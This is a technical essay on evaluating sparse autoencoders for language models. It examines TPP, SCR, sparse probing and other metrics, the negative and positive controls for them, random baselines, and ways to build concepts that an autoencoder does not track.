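TPP needs a set of related classes, such as the professions of people in short biographies. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train one linear probe per class to detect that class.
2. Pick a class and give every latent the score (w · P)(a⁺ − a⁻). Here w is the latent's decoder direction, P is the weights of the class's probe, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the latent's average activations on examples inside and outside the class.
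3. Set the N latents with the highest scores to zero.
4. Measure how much accuracy each probe loses.
5. Subtract the average loss of the other classes' probes from the loss of the class's own probe.
6. Repeat for the other classes and average the results.

Suppose there are four professions, every probe starts at 95% accuracy, and the researcher removes ten latents chosen for dentists. The table gives invented accuracies for three SAEs after the removal.

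| SAE | Dentist | Accountant | Architect | Attorney | Damage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentists have their own latents | 65% | 93% | 94% | 92% | 30 − 2 = 28 points |
| Professions share latents | 65% | 70% | 75% | 71% | 30 − 23 = 7 points |
| Dentists are spread over many latents | 91% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 4 − 1 = 3 points |

A low score can therefore mean that the classes share latents, or that N is too small to cover the concept. On real models, the score depends heavily on N. For a published Gemma-2-2b SAE with about 65,000 latents, Chanin measured an average gap of 2.5 points at N = 10 and 34.5 points at N = 500. Repeat runs at N = 10 had a standard deviation of about 1 point, which is 39% of the score.

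### What the probe reads

Karvonen and colleagues trained the probes on the model's activations in 2024, and SAEBench does the same, although Chanin's appendix describes them as trained on the latents. The formula in step 2 takes the dot product of a decoder direction and the probe's weights, which makes sense only if the probe takes vectors in activation space as input. Training on activations also fits the audit's finding that shuffling an SAE's decoder destroys its TPP score, since shuffling would not affect a probe trained on the latents. The synthetic version probably trains its probes on activations too, but confirming this would require checking the code.

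The difference matters for the control. Karvonen and colleagues explain that SAEBench adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after removing latents. The probe therefore reads

x′ = x − Σ zⱼwⱼ

where the sum runs over the removed latents, zⱼ is the activation of latent j, and wⱼ is its decoder direction. Anything the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in x′. An untracked feature has no latent, so nearly all of it survives whichever latents the researcher removes, and its probe should keep working. An SAE with clean latents should therefore score close to zero on the control. Choosing the most damaging latents could push the score slightly higher, but they have little to damage.

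### A control built from siblings

Chanin built 30 tracked and 30 untracked groups, each made of four siblings from the lowest level of the trees. For example, features 2,688 to 2,691 form a tracked group, and features 8,000 to 8,003 form an untracked one. The siblings take the place of the professions.

This design avoids the parent problem because the siblings' shared parent is active in every example. The parent's latent therefore gets a score near zero in step 2, and removing it would affect all four probes about equally. Removing other latents could still affect one probe more than the others in weaker ways, such as through latents that have mixed in part of an untracked feature or through chance overlap between directions. A trained SAE may also have latents for a few features that Chanin counts as untracked.

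However, the groups are short of data. The target was 2,000 examples per sibling, but by the earlier calculation, feature 2,688 fires only about 130 times in a pool of 60,000 activations, and feature 8,000 about 37 times. With a fifth of the examples held out for testing, the probe for feature 8,000 has about 30 positives to learn 768 weights from. It will learn the feature's direction along with accidental patterns, such as a frequent tracked feature that happened to be active in most of the positives. Removing the tracked feature's latent could then change the probe's predictions, so even the oracle might score above zero.

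### Higher correlations on untracked features

The table gives the correlations between TPP scores and the two measures of SAE quality:

| Groups | GT-MCC, N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 | GT-F1, N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.49 |
| Untracked | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 | −0.03 | +0.36 | +0.25 |

Even without the control, TPP fails on tracked groups at N = 10, which Chanin treats as the standard setting. It has no correlation with GT-MCC and a strong negative correlation with GT-F1.

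The control also shows that TPP correlates more strongly with GT-MCC on features the SAE doesn't track than on features it does, at all three values of N. Random noise doesn't easily explain this, because the untracked groups have fewer examples, so noise should weaken their correlations more. But the gap between −0.03 and +0.42 is not large for 35 SAEs, many of which are similar. The figures for N = 100 and N = 500 may come from only 15 SAEs, as with sparse probing.

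L0 may explain much of the tracked row. Karvonen and colleagues found that TPP unexpectedly favored SAEs with an L0 above 400, far beyond the usual range. If TPP also rises with L0 on the synthetic data, it should correlate positively with GT-MCC and negatively with GT-F1, for the reasons given earlier. The tracked row has these signs at N = 100 and N = 500, but in the untracked row both correlations are positive.

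Chanin suggests that TPP is detecting some kind of mixing between tracked and untracked features, though he notes that the pattern varies a lot between synthetic models. Mixing is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't fit the sign of the correlation. A latent that mixes features usually matches its own feature less well, so SAEs with more mixing should have lower quality. If mixing raises the control score, the score should fall as quality rises.

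Matryoshka SAEs could resolve this, since they are prone to hedging but have the best average quality. If they also have the highest control scores, the correlation across the panel would be positive even if mixing lowers quality within each design. Computing the correlation separately for each design would test this.

Another possibility is that the better SAEs have learned some of the supposedly untracked siblings. If a tenth of the 120 siblings in the 30 groups had their own latents and scored 0.4 each, while the rest scored zero, the average control score would be 0.04. Differences this small could still produce a correlation of +0.75. Checking each SAE for latents that match the 120 siblings would show whether it has learned any of them.

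### TPP on the variant models

The results look quite different on the three variants of the synthetic model. These are the correlations with GT-MCC at N = 10:

| Synthetic model | SAEs | Tracked, all SAEs | Untracked, all SAEs | Untracked, trained SAEs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39 | +0.18 | +0.38 | +0.42 |
| Firing rates halved | 9 | +0.65 | +0.17 | +0.60 |
| Firing rates × 1.5 | 9 | +0.77 | +0.18 | +1.00 |
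| Spread of strengths × 2.5 | 9 | +0.75 | −0.03 | +0.90 |

In the columns for all SAEs, the reversal occurs only on the standard model. On each variant, TPP correlates well with quality on tracked groups and hardly at all on untracked groups, as a good metric should.

The last column undermines that reading. Among the five trained SAEs on each variant, control scores rise with quality, perfectly in one case. The low correlations for all nine SAEs seem to come from the four that Chanin built or broke by hand. If the trained SAEs were in perfect order but the oracle had the lowest control score, followed by the shuffled SAE and the two random ones, the correlation across all nine would be about 0.2, close to the +0.18 in the table.

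If that is what happened, TPP correctly detected nothing in the oracle but detected something in the trained SAEs. This would suggest mixing, overlap or extra latents for untracked siblings as the cause, since those affect trained SAEs and not the oracle.

The correlations in the tracked column are also weaker evidence than they look. The three variants gave +0.65 to +0.77, but by the earlier calculation, a metric that only separates the oracle and the random SAEs from the rest would average 0.70 on a panel of nine. Chanin doesn't report the tracked correlations for the trained SAEs alone, so it isn't clear whether TPP can rank them.

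Five SAEs are too few to establish much, and differences in L0 could also affect the result, so the variants don't show whether the reversal occurs with TPP.

### How SCR works

In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples of SCR, the target is profession (professor or nurse) and the misleading cue is gender.

1. Train a probe only on male professors and female nurses. Either profession or gender gives the right answer, so the probe learns some of each.
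2. Train a second probe to detect gender, and use it to find the N latents most closely associated with gender.
3. Set those latents to zero.
4. Test the first probe's accuracy at identifying profession on a balanced set, which also includes female professors and male nurses.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

SCR = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a clean probe − accuracy before)

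The clean probe is trained to detect profession directly. On Pythia-70m, a very small language model, the biased probe identified profession with 72% accuracy. The best result with any SAE was 91%, while accuracy at identifying gender fell from 77% to 52%, about chance. If a clean probe reached 95%, the SCR score would be (91 − 72)/(95 − 72), or 0.83.

The score also depends on how the biased probe was trained. With a large batch size, Karvonen and colleagues' probe on Gemma-2-2b barely learned gender, so there was little bias to remove. On the synthetic data, Chanin found that raising the batch size from 16 to 64 lowered SCR's correlation with GT-MCC from +0.79 to +0.54.

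### Why SCR has no negative control

In an SCR control, the cue would be an untracked feature. The SAE has no latent for it, so removing latents should not stop the probe from relying on it.

Chanin could not find enough samples to run this. SCR needs samples with every combination of target and cue, and he required at least 100 of each in a pool of 60,000. If the target and cue fire independently with probabilities p_T and p_S, the combination in which both are active requires

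60,000 × p_T × p_S ≥ 100

Two equally frequent features meet this condition only if each fires on at least 4.1% of samples. The most frequent untracked features fire on about 0.12%, so a pair of them would fire together about 0.09 times in the whole pool. Even a very frequent target wouldn't help, because an untracked cue that fires on 72 samples in the pool can't fire together with the target on 100. Chanin also tried counting a target or cue as active whenever either of two untracked features fired, but never reached 100 samples with both target and cue active.

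The same requirement excludes most tracked features. Chanin's example of an SCR pair is features 317 and 1,422, which by calculation fire together only about 10 times in 60,000 samples. Fewer than 1% of random pairs of tracked features would qualify, and his program made at most 15 draws for each type of task. He still got 9, 11 and 12 tasks with his three seeds, so the program presumably favors frequent features. The SCR results probably cover only a small set of unusually frequent features near the tops of the trees.

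The simplest remedy is to generate more samples. A cue that fires on 0.12% of samples and a target that fires on 10% would fire together 100 times in about 830,000 samples. The program can generate that many in about three seconds on one H100 at the speed given earlier. A pair in which both features fire on 0.12% of samples would need about 70 million samples, which would take four minutes.

A researcher could also switch the target and cue on or off and let the program draw every other feature as usual. This would give as many examples of each combination as needed, but the samples could be unrealistic. A feature in a tree can fire only if its ancestors do, so the researcher would have to switch those on too. All features also share random numbers, so the other features should be slightly more or less likely to fire depending on whether the target and cue fire. Choosing a target and cue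 outside the trees avoids the first problem. Generating a larger pool of samples normally and keeping only the wanted combinations avoids both. Chanin does not report trying either method.

Deleting latents, as suggested earlier for sparse probing, would work with the existing pool. The researcher would keep Chanin's frequent tracked cues but delete the latents that represent them, then check whether SCR still shows an improvement.

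### The oracle's poor score

SCR had no negative control, so the clearest evidence against it came from a positive control, the oracle. The oracle has a perfect latent for every cue in these tasks, so it should get the best score. At N = 10, however, Chanin found that 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the oracle.

The correlations with quality also change sign as N grows:

| | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
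|---|---|---|---|
| GT-MCC | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| GT-F1 | +0.41 | −0.34 | −0.42 |

At N = 50, the correlation with GT-MCC is already −0.31.

Chanin doesn't explain the oracle's score, but a small calculation suggests a possible explanation. Suppose the target adds 4 to the biased probe's total when it is active, and the cue adds 6. In training, either both are active or neither is, so the total is 10 or 0, and the probe's cut-off is 5. Removing the oracle's latent for the cue removes the cue completely. A worse SAE might have a latent with a cosine similarity of only 0.6 to the cue, and removing that latent would remove 0.6², or 36%, of the cue.

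| Active in the sample | Before removal | Oracle | Worse SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and cue | 10, right | 4, wrong | 7.8, right |
| Target only | 4, wrong | 4, wrong | 4, wrong |
| Cue only | 6, wrong | 0, right | 3.8, right |
| Neither | 0, right | 0, right | 0, right |
| **Accuracy** | **50%** | **50%** | **75%** |

If a clean probe is always right, the oracle gets an SCR score of 0 and the worse SAE gets 0.5. The oracle scores 0 because, although it removes the cue perfectly, the probe still has a cut-off that was set with the cue present. An even worse SAE that removed less than 17% of the cue would also score 0. The score is therefore highest for SAEs of middling quality, which could explain why SCR correlates positively with quality among the trained SAEs at N = 10 even though many of them score higher than the oracle.

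This problem may be milder on text. Removing a latent for "male" and another for "female" would shift the probe's total in opposite directions for the two groups, so the cut-off could stay roughly right. In the synthetic tasks the cue is either active or absent, so removing it can only shift the total one way. The oracle's poor score could therefore be partly due to the synthetic version. Moving the probe's cut-off after the removal would show how much of the poor score remains.

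A simpler possible cause of the negative correlations at large N is that better SAEs lose more of the information the probe needs. At N = 500, the researcher removes about 12% of the latents in a synthetic SAE, although removing one latent from the oracle is enough to remove a single-feature cue. The other 499 may include the target's own latent. Removing that latent from the oracle deletes the target completely, while removing its counterpart from the worse SAE leaves 64% of the target in place.

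Karvonen and colleagues presented their main SAEBench results at N = 20, where Chanin's correlation with GT-MCC is still positive, and said that 500 latents are too many for a person to examine. The result at N = 500 therefore may not count against SCR as it is meant to be used. But on the synthetic data the correlation turns negative between N = 20 and N = 50, and Karvonen and colleagues found that comparisons between SAE designs stayed consistent from N = 5 to N = 50. In 2024, they had called the choice of N an open problem and increased N until the SAEs' scores differed significantly. This shows that SCR can distinguish SAEs, but not that it ranks them correctly.

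The variant models add little evidence because each correlation comes from only five SAEs. At N = 10, SCR's correlation with GT-MCC among the trained SAEs was +0.90 with more variable strengths, +0.30 with halved firing rates and −0.10 with firing rates multiplied by 1.5. Chanin considers these differences too large to be noise from the choice of tasks. But if the true correlation were +0.65 in every model, a random sample of five SAEs would still give −0.10 or lower roughly one time in ten.

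### Scores that fall during training

Karvonen and colleagues advised researchers to monitor both metrics during SAE training as a sanity check, and to use them only to supplement other evaluations. Chanin ran this check on four SAEs for Gemma-2-2b, each trained on 1.5 billion tokens. After the first 100 million tokens, TPP scores rose for all four SAEs at N = 10 but fell by 0.02 to 0.06 per billion tokens for all four at N = 50 and above. SCR scores also fell for all four at N = 50 and above, and at every N for the two BatchTopK SAEs. Reconstruction and sparse probing improved over the same period.

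In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that both scores rose on average during training when they removed up to 50 latents. Their training runs lasted only 200 million tokens, and SCR reached 85% of its final score in the first 20 million. Their result is compatible with Chanin's if the scores rise quickly at first and then decline slowly. Chanin says the declines at N = 500 imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but he leaves the untrained SAEs out of this analysis. His slopes support the narrower criticism that a researcher who picked a checkpoint by either score at large N would tend to stop training too early.

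## Controls on real language models

A negative control on Gemma-2-2b cannot test sparse probing if the researcher also uses sparse probing to find the untracked concepts, by looking for ones that a probe can detect in the raw activations but not in a few of the SAE's latents. Sparse probing will pass this control however bad a metric it is, because the researcher chose the concepts for their low scores. The search also leaves out the concepts that would show the metric failing. If the SAE has no latent for a concept but other latents carry enough information about it to give a high score, the researcher will count the concept as tracked.

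One control is to test the metric on an SAE with random weights. If the metric gives that SAE a good score, the score can't be due to anything the SAE learned. Another control is to keep the SAE working but withhold one concept from it. This is closer to the synthetic control but harder to do.

### Shuffled and random autoencoders

Chanin took a published Gemma-2-2b SAE with 16,384 latents and made two broken copies like those in his synthetic panel, one with a shuffled decoder and one with random weights and a matching L0. He then ran six metrics on each version, three times each. Besides sparse probing, TPP and SCR, he used:

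- sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets in place of five.
- Automated interpretation, in which one language model describes what makes a latent fire and another uses the description to predict whether it will fire on new text.
- RAVEL, which tests whether changing some latents can edit one attribute of a thing without changing its other attributes. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

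| Metric | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Chanin used fewer datasets and latents than usual to save compute, so these scores can be compared with one another but not with scores from the full suite.

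Shuffling the decoder doesn't affect scores on sparse probing, sae-probes or automated interpretation, because none of these metrics uses the decoder. That is acceptable for studying when latents fire, but a researcher who plans to steer a model by adding a latent's decoder direction can't tell from these scores whether the direction is right.

The random SAE scores lower than the intact one on all six metrics, which Chanin counts as a pass. He also warns that someone could mistake its sparse-probing score of 0.744 for that of a weak but meaningful SAE. If guessing scores 0.5, the random SAE's gain over guessing is about two thirds of the intact SAE's. Each of its latents is a random function of the activation, and with 16,384 of them, a few will correlate with almost any given concept. The baseline for sparse probing on this model is therefore closer to 0.74 than to 0.5, at least at k =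 5 on these datasets. A score of 0.74 on an untracked concept would not be evidence of leakage through learned latents.

RAVEL's floor is also misleading, because an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. The score averages how often an edit changes the target attribute and how often it leaves the other attributes alone, and doing nothing scores about 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The broken SAEs therefore score worse than doing nothing, and the intact SAE scores only 0.2 better.

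Chanin's figures don't support his claim that TPP's fall is well outside the noise. The intact SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 across the three runs, so the gap of 0.042 is about 1.4 standard deviations, and a t-test would not rule out chance at the 5% level. In his other runs, at N = 500, the same SAE scored 0.400 with a standard deviation of 0.006, so repeating the test at N = 500 would probably show whether the fall is real.

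SCR's score falls clearly, even though the metric failed on the synthetic oracle. Removing latents from a broken SAE achieves nothing useful, so its SCR score of zero is correct. This doesn't show that SCR can rank working SAEs. A random SAE also has no learned latents for parents and no mixed latents, so a metric that responds to leakage through such latents can pass this test easily. The TPP and SCR results therefore can't replace a control on an untracked concept.

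### The 113-dataset version of sparse probing

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) collected the 113 datasets used in sae-probes. The tasks include deciding whether a headline ran on the front page and whether a place in New York is in Manhattan. The probe works as in ordinary sparse probing, except that a penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful latents to zero. Cross-validation sets the strength of the penalty.

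Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable metric in his audit. At k = 1, it can distinguish two SAEs with one run each if their scores differ by 0.004, whereas ordinary sparse probing needs a difference of 0.035. But a repeatable score can still depend on the wrong latents. One task is to decide whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". The eight latents that Kantamneni and colleagues selected for it included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects and materials related to scientific experiments. The second presumably correlated with the answer by accident. When the researchers kept only the most relevant latent, the probe did slightly better on test sentences that differed from the training data.

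L0 may also distort control scores on real models. On Gemma-2-9b, probes did better with SAEs that had a higher L0, while SAE width made relatively little difference. Researchers who compare sparse-probing scores on real models should therefore match the SAEs on L0, as on synthetic data.

Chanin's synthetic controls used ordinary sparse probing, so they don't test sae-probes on untracked features. A synthetic version of sae-probes would be easy to make, since its main improvements over ordinary sparse probing are more tasks and a better-tuned probe.

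### Partly random baselines

Any working SAE should beat one with entirely random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses harder baselines, which are trained SAEs in which one part stays at or near its random starting values. The first has a fixed random decoder. The second trains the decoder, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third has a fixed random encoder, except for its thresholds, which are trained. The table gives scores for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2b that Chanin used.

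| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The SAE whose decoder stayed close to its initial values scored within about 0.03 of the fully trained one on automated interpretation. The paper concludes that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every metric. Its main comparison uses the fixed decoder for sparse probing and the nearly fixed one for RAVEL. Across the models and layers tested, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing at k = 1 and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs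 are equally good.

The right baseline also depends on which part of the SAE a metric uses. Sparse probing uses only the encoder, so an SAE with a fixed decoder and a trained encoder is not a null case for it. An SAE with a fixed encoder is a better control, and it scores 8 points below the fully trained SAE at k = 1 and 12 points below at k = 5. Chanin found a similar gap of 11 points at k = 5 with entirely random weights.

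The nearly fixed decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature at right angles to that point:

w = 0.8r + 0.6f

If the 73,728 directions in these SAEs were random, the closest one to a given feature would have a similarity of only about 0.09. Standard SAEs on the synthetic model averaged 0.60, so this baseline could learn features about as well as a mediocre SAE. Raising the minimum similarity to the random start from 0.8 to 0.95 allows a similarity to the feature of only 0.31. That change lowered RAVEL from 0.728 to 0.681 and sparse probing at k = 1 from 0.659 to 0.637. Partial learning may therefore explain some of the baseline's performance, but a decoder held much closer to its random start still did nearly as well.

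RAVEL's floor explains some of the other apparent matches between baselines and fully trained SAEs. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2b, fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 on RAVEL and most baselines scored 0.49. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 on sparse probing, as if its latents carried no information. It still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The SAEs on these layers score alike because none of them edits much better than doing nothing.

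*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* uses a random baseline for a different question, whether SAEs trained with different seeds learn the same directions. When compute was limited, the similarity between decoders was within 1.5% of the random baseline, even though reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving. Without the baseline, a researcher could mistake that similarity for agreement between the SAEs.

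### Random language models

A researcher can also randomize the language model and train the SAE normally. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used automated interpretation to score how well a language model, given a description of a latent, could recognize the tokens that activate it. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained version.

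In another control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. The scores fell almost to chance. A random transformer, by contrast, still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word, and "fires on this word" is a correct description of it. Consistent with this explanation, latents from random models tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens. In trained models, latents became less tied to particular tokens in deeper layers.

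Automated interpretation can therefore correctly predict when a latent fires without being evidence that the language model learned the concept. The random model is also an imperfect negative control, because its activations still carry information about the input words. A stricter control would probe SAEs trained on the random model for a concept that depends on context, such as sarcasm. The random model doesn't compute sarcasm, so the SAE can't have a latent for it, and a high score would have to come from words that tend to accompany sarcasm.

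### Annotated and edited images

The most successful metrics under this kind of control come from image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations, using photographs with human labels for features such as the pattern on a bird's belly or the objects in a scene.

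One of the two metrics finds up to three latents whose combined firing best predicts each label and reports the F1 score. The other uses pairs of images, made with an image generator, that differ in one attribute. If a latent represents stripes, it should start firing when an edit adds stripes and stop when an edit removes them.

Both scores fell clearly for the untrained SAE and the random activations, and the score from edited images dropped almost to zero. The existing metrics did worse. One, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other, hardly changed. Another, which measures whether the SAE keeps similar images close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The experiments don't show whether the new metrics would work on language models.

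The edited images also deal with some kinds of leakage. Suppose an SAE has no latent for striped bellies, and the matching procedure picks a latent for a habitat where striped birds live. That latent predicts the label fairly well, but it shouldn't respond when stripes are added to a bird, because the edit doesn't change the habitat. A latent for bellies in general wouldn't respond either, though one that had mixed in some of the stripe feature might. Klotz and colleagues also checked that latents for attributes they hadn't edited stayed stable, which is a negative control on real concepts where the right answer is known. A researcher could try the same test with pairs of sentences, though changing one concept in a sentence often changes others.

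### Which concepts do autoencoders miss?

A negative control on a working SAE needs a concept that the SAE does not track. Rare concepts are one place to look, because an SAE should be more likely to miss them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this with 3,200 synthetic features whose firing rates ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents on each input, recovered 43% of the features, and the three other designs recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

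But frequency alone doesn't determine which features an SAE recovers. When every feature fired equally often, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE found close matches for only three features. A rare concept is a reasonable candidate for a control, but a researcher still has to check whether the SAE has a latent for it.

Results also depend on the SAE's training data. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". They trained basic SAEs on activations from either such sentences or general web text. When they replaced the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, the SAEs trained on the task sentences preserved the model's performance on the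 task well, but those trained on web text did not. They suggest that the task data was a better fit.

A concept's magnitude can also affect whether an SAE learns a latent for it. An earlier version of the paper with the same title, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), describes "feature occlusion": when two attributes mattered to the task, SAEs tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even when the difference was slight. Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small synthetic model.

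### Supervised dictionaries

An occluded attribute may be the closest thing to a known untracked feature in a real language model. The model uses the attribute and the researcher has labels for it, but the SAE seems to have no latent for it. Its direction is also known, because Makelov and colleagues used labels to compute a set of directions, called a supervised dictionary.

For the task above, they labelled each sentence with the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and the order of the names. The direction for "Mary is the answer" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. An activation is then approximately

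x ≈ average + d(single name) + d(repeated name) + d(order)

These reconstructions largely preserved the model's performance. Swapping one name's direction for another's also changed the model's prediction in the expected way.

A researcher who has labels and directions for the attributes can repeat the check used on synthetic data and find the highest cosine and F1 that any latent reaches for each attribute. Selecting concepts by F1 alone would bring back the circularity, because F1 is closely related to sparse probing at k = 1. The cosine is computed from the decoder, which sparse probing doesn't use, so a low cosine is more independent evidence that the autoencoder has no latent for the attribute.

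Neither value is conclusive, because an average over sentences about Mary includes anything else those sentences tend to share, and an SAE may divide up the information differently. Makelov and colleagues give the extreme example of an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of the two names and their order. Such an SAE could represent each sentence with one latent, but none of its latents would mean "Mary" by itself.

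The method also requires a task that researchers understand well enough to label, and these sentences follow a fixed template. A supervised dictionary can therefore provide a few well-understood concepts as controls, but not a random sample of the concepts an SAE misses.

### Withholding a concept on purpose

A researcher can also create an untracked concept in at least four ways, but neither Chanin nor the other studies above used any of them to test a metric.

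| Method | Why the concept is untracked | Leakage that remains | Closest existing work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete its latents | No remaining latent matches it | Parents, co-firing and narrower latents | TPP and SCR remove latents to measure the effect on a probe |
| Use a narrower SAE | Only a wider SAE has a matching latent | All the routes found in ordinary SAEs | The experiments on feature hedging added latents to narrow SAEs |
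| Remove it from the training text | The SAE never saw it | Related concepts and erratic firing | Makelov and colleagues compared two training sets |
| Add an artificial direction | The direction is new to the SAE | Overlapping directions | The synthetic model |

Deletion takes the least work because it can be done on a published SAE. To withhold French, a researcher would delete the latents for French and run sparse probing on French again. If the accuracy hardly fell, high accuracy would be poor evidence that an SAE has a latent for French.

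It is difficult to find the right latents to delete. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined latents that seemed to represent reasoning because they responded differently to reasoning and other text. Between 45% and 90% of them, depending on the model and setup, also fired when a few associated tokens appeared in text with no reasoning. Deleting such latents would stop the autoencoder from tracking some of the vocabulary of reasoning, but not necessarily reasoning itself.

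It is better to choose which latents to delete using separate data, with the decoder direction as a second criterion. Choosing them with the metric itself doesn't help, because at k = 1, deleting the latent that the probe would have chosen only gives the score of the next-ranked latent. A concept may also have many latents, such as separate ones for French recipes and French news, so the researcher should delete them in stages and plot the score. The score of a random SAE gives a floor for comparison.

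However, deleting a latent after training can't reproduce hedging, in which an SAE that never had room for a French latent may mix parts of French into other latents. This mixing is less likely in an SAE that had a French latent throughout training.

A narrower SAE solves this problem because it was trained without the latent. The researcher looks for a latent in a wide SAE that has no counterpart in a narrow one, judged by both direction and firing, and uses it to define the control concept. Matryoshka SAEs make this easier because one of their nested subsets can serve as the narrow SAE. But these subsets hedge more, so they may leak more than an ordinary SAE of the same width.

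As with synthetic data, the negatives also have to contain the concept's parent. For example, if only the wide SAE has a latent for digits in base64 text, the negatives should be base64 text without digits.

This comparison could also explain why width made little difference to probes in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments. The narrow SAEs may already have had latents for most of the 113 concepts, or the probes may have worked without them. If a concept has its own latent only in the wide SAE but its probing score is the same in both, sparse probing isn't measuring whether the latent exists.

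Removing a concept such as French from the training text takes more compute, because it requires training a new SAE. Each SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU. The language model doesn't change, so it still represents French when it reads French. But filters miss some text, such as a French phrase quoted in an English news article. The SAE may also behave unusually on French. It encounters ordinary untracked features during training, but too rarely to give them latents. French activations would be new to it, and latents for other languages might fire in odd ways. A high control score could come from this novelty rather than from leakage that affects ordinary SAEs.

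Adding an artificial direction gives the most control. The researcher picks a random direction d and adds it to a chosen half of the activations:

x′ = x + c·d

The labels are then certain, and because the choice is random, the artificial feature has no parent and doesn't tend to fire with anything else. Its direction d can still overlap with the encoder directions of existing latents. The best match for d among 16,384 random encoder directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08. The latents in the Gemma-2-2b SAE that Chanin broke have an average threshold of 3.13. If their encoder directions have length 1, it would take a strength c of nearly 40 to make an inactive latent fire, though a smaller c could be enough for one already close to its threshold. Raising c from zero would show how strong a feature has to be for sparse probing to detect it when no latent tracks it.

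The researcher could then add other kinds of leakage one at a time. Adding d only where a particular latent fires would give d a parent feature that the SAE tracks. Training the SAE on the altered activations would allow hedging, although the SAE might then learn a latent for d. The language model never learned to use d, so this control doesn't work for metrics such as RAVEL, which depend on the model's answers.

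A researcher could also use an artificial direction d to build the missing control for SCR. Chanin couldn't build one because his untracked features fired too rarely, but d can be added as often as needed. In the training set, the researcher would add d to every professor's biography and to none of the nurses', with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The probe would learn to rely partly on d. In the test set, half of the biographies in each profession would have d. The SAE has no latent for d, so removing latents should hardly improve the probe, and SCR should be close to zero.

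Replacing d with the decoder direction of an existing latent turns this into a positive control. If that latent's encoder detects the addition, removing the latent should eliminate most of the cue, and SCR should be high. A low score would suggest that the synthetic oracle's poor result also applies to real activations.
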